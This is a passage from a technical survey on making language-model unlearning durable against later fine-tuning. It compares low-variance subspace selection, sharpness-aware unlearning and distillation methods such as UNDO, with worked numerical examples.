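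A simplified case shows why the amount of variation matters. Consider a linear layer trained by ordinary gradient descent, with inputs that have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another. Unlearning has introduced an error along each. If training removes 10% of the remaining error along the dominant direction at every step, it removes only 0.1% along the minor one. After 50 steps, the shares of error left are

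$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.999^{50}\approx0.951.$$

Training has almost completely undone the change along the dominant direction and barely affected the other.

An attacker who knows about this defense might concentrate on the minor directions. *RepSelect* (2026), whose edits also lie in a low-variance subspace, tested such an attack by restricting the attacker's updates to that subspace, which the attacker had to estimate from its own training data. The attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did over ten passes, but the estimate may have been inaccurate.

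These results suggest that selection can make unlearning more durable by targeting places that later training rarely changes. This criterion differs from localization because these places need not be where the model stores the fact. A method could fail if the model can still use the fact to answer through dominant directions that the method didn't change.

### Training against small weight changes

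Sharpness-aware unlearning tries to make forgetting durable through the training procedure itself. Chongyu Fan and colleagues proposed it in 2025. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ordinary NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights can reverse unlearning. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights that keep the forget loss low even after the worst small change $\delta$:

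$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\Big].$$

Each training step first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that most quickly undoes forgetting. It computes the forget gradient there, then returns to the starting weights and updates them using that gradient.

Suppose the forget loss rises by $\tfrac12 a s^2$ when an attacker moves the weights a distance $s$. With $a=400$, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 2, but with $a=4$ the same move raises it by 0.02. The second model is more robust, even though both had the same low loss before the attack.

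The protection covers only weight changes of about size $\rho$, and an attacker can train past that distance. A model can also have this protection without losing the underlying knowledge. The survey notes that smoother solutions resist both relearning and jailbreak prompts, which would be useful even if the knowledge remained.

### Distillation after unlearning

Distillation trains a student model to reproduce another model's output probabilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, used it to test how much matching outputs can achieve. They trained a 100-million-weight model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model only on English as an ideal example of a model without Korean.

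They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on both languages. One began with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights. Both matched the outputs almost perfectly. When trained on Korean for up to 500 steps, however, the student that began with the bilingual model's weights learned it much faster than the other, which learned at nearly the same speed as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the skills to forget.

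This is strong evidence that the formerly bilingual student still held something useful for Korean. The researchers tried several learning rates and compared the fastest recovery at each number of steps, so the result doesn't depend on one weak attack. It also shows a limit of Ren and colleagues' definition of unlearning, which compares only output distributions and so counts this student as almost perfectly unlearned.

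No developer has an ideal model to copy, so Lee, Foote and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a loss that makes predictions on forget text as uncertain as possible, then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized model. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

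Teacher quality still matters. In arithmetic, the RMU teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction, which it was meant to retain, and 6.8% on multiplication and division, which it was meant to unlearn. The teacher trained for uncertainty did better on both counts, scoring 80% and 1.3%. Distillation after RMU improved robustness, but less than distillation from the uncertainty-trained teacher.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. The researchers' cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

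$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random initial weights. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains 6% of a random one. Raising $\alpha$ removes more of the old model but makes the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

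The evidence for durable removal is currently stronger for distillation than for FRP. After distillation, some small models relearned the removed skill at close to the speed of a model that had never had it, while FRP's ES after the stronger attack was still more than twice the control's. Distillation also resisted relearning substantially better than sharpness-aware training in Lee, Foote and colleagues' tests. But these comparisons don't test distillation and FRP on the same task, and removing Korean is different from removing a few facts about an author. They also don't account for the resources each method needs, and pruning needs only a few hundred text samples to choose its weights.

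Selection might still reduce the compute needed for distillation. UNDO adds noise throughout the model, so much of the repair restores abilities unrelated to the forget set. A useful experiment would damage only selected layers or weights in one copy of the model, damage an equal number chosen at random in another, and repair both with the same amount of distillation. If the copy with selected damage relearned the forget set more slowly at equal utility, localization would be useful in practice even where it doesn't improve the initial trade-off between forgetting and retention.
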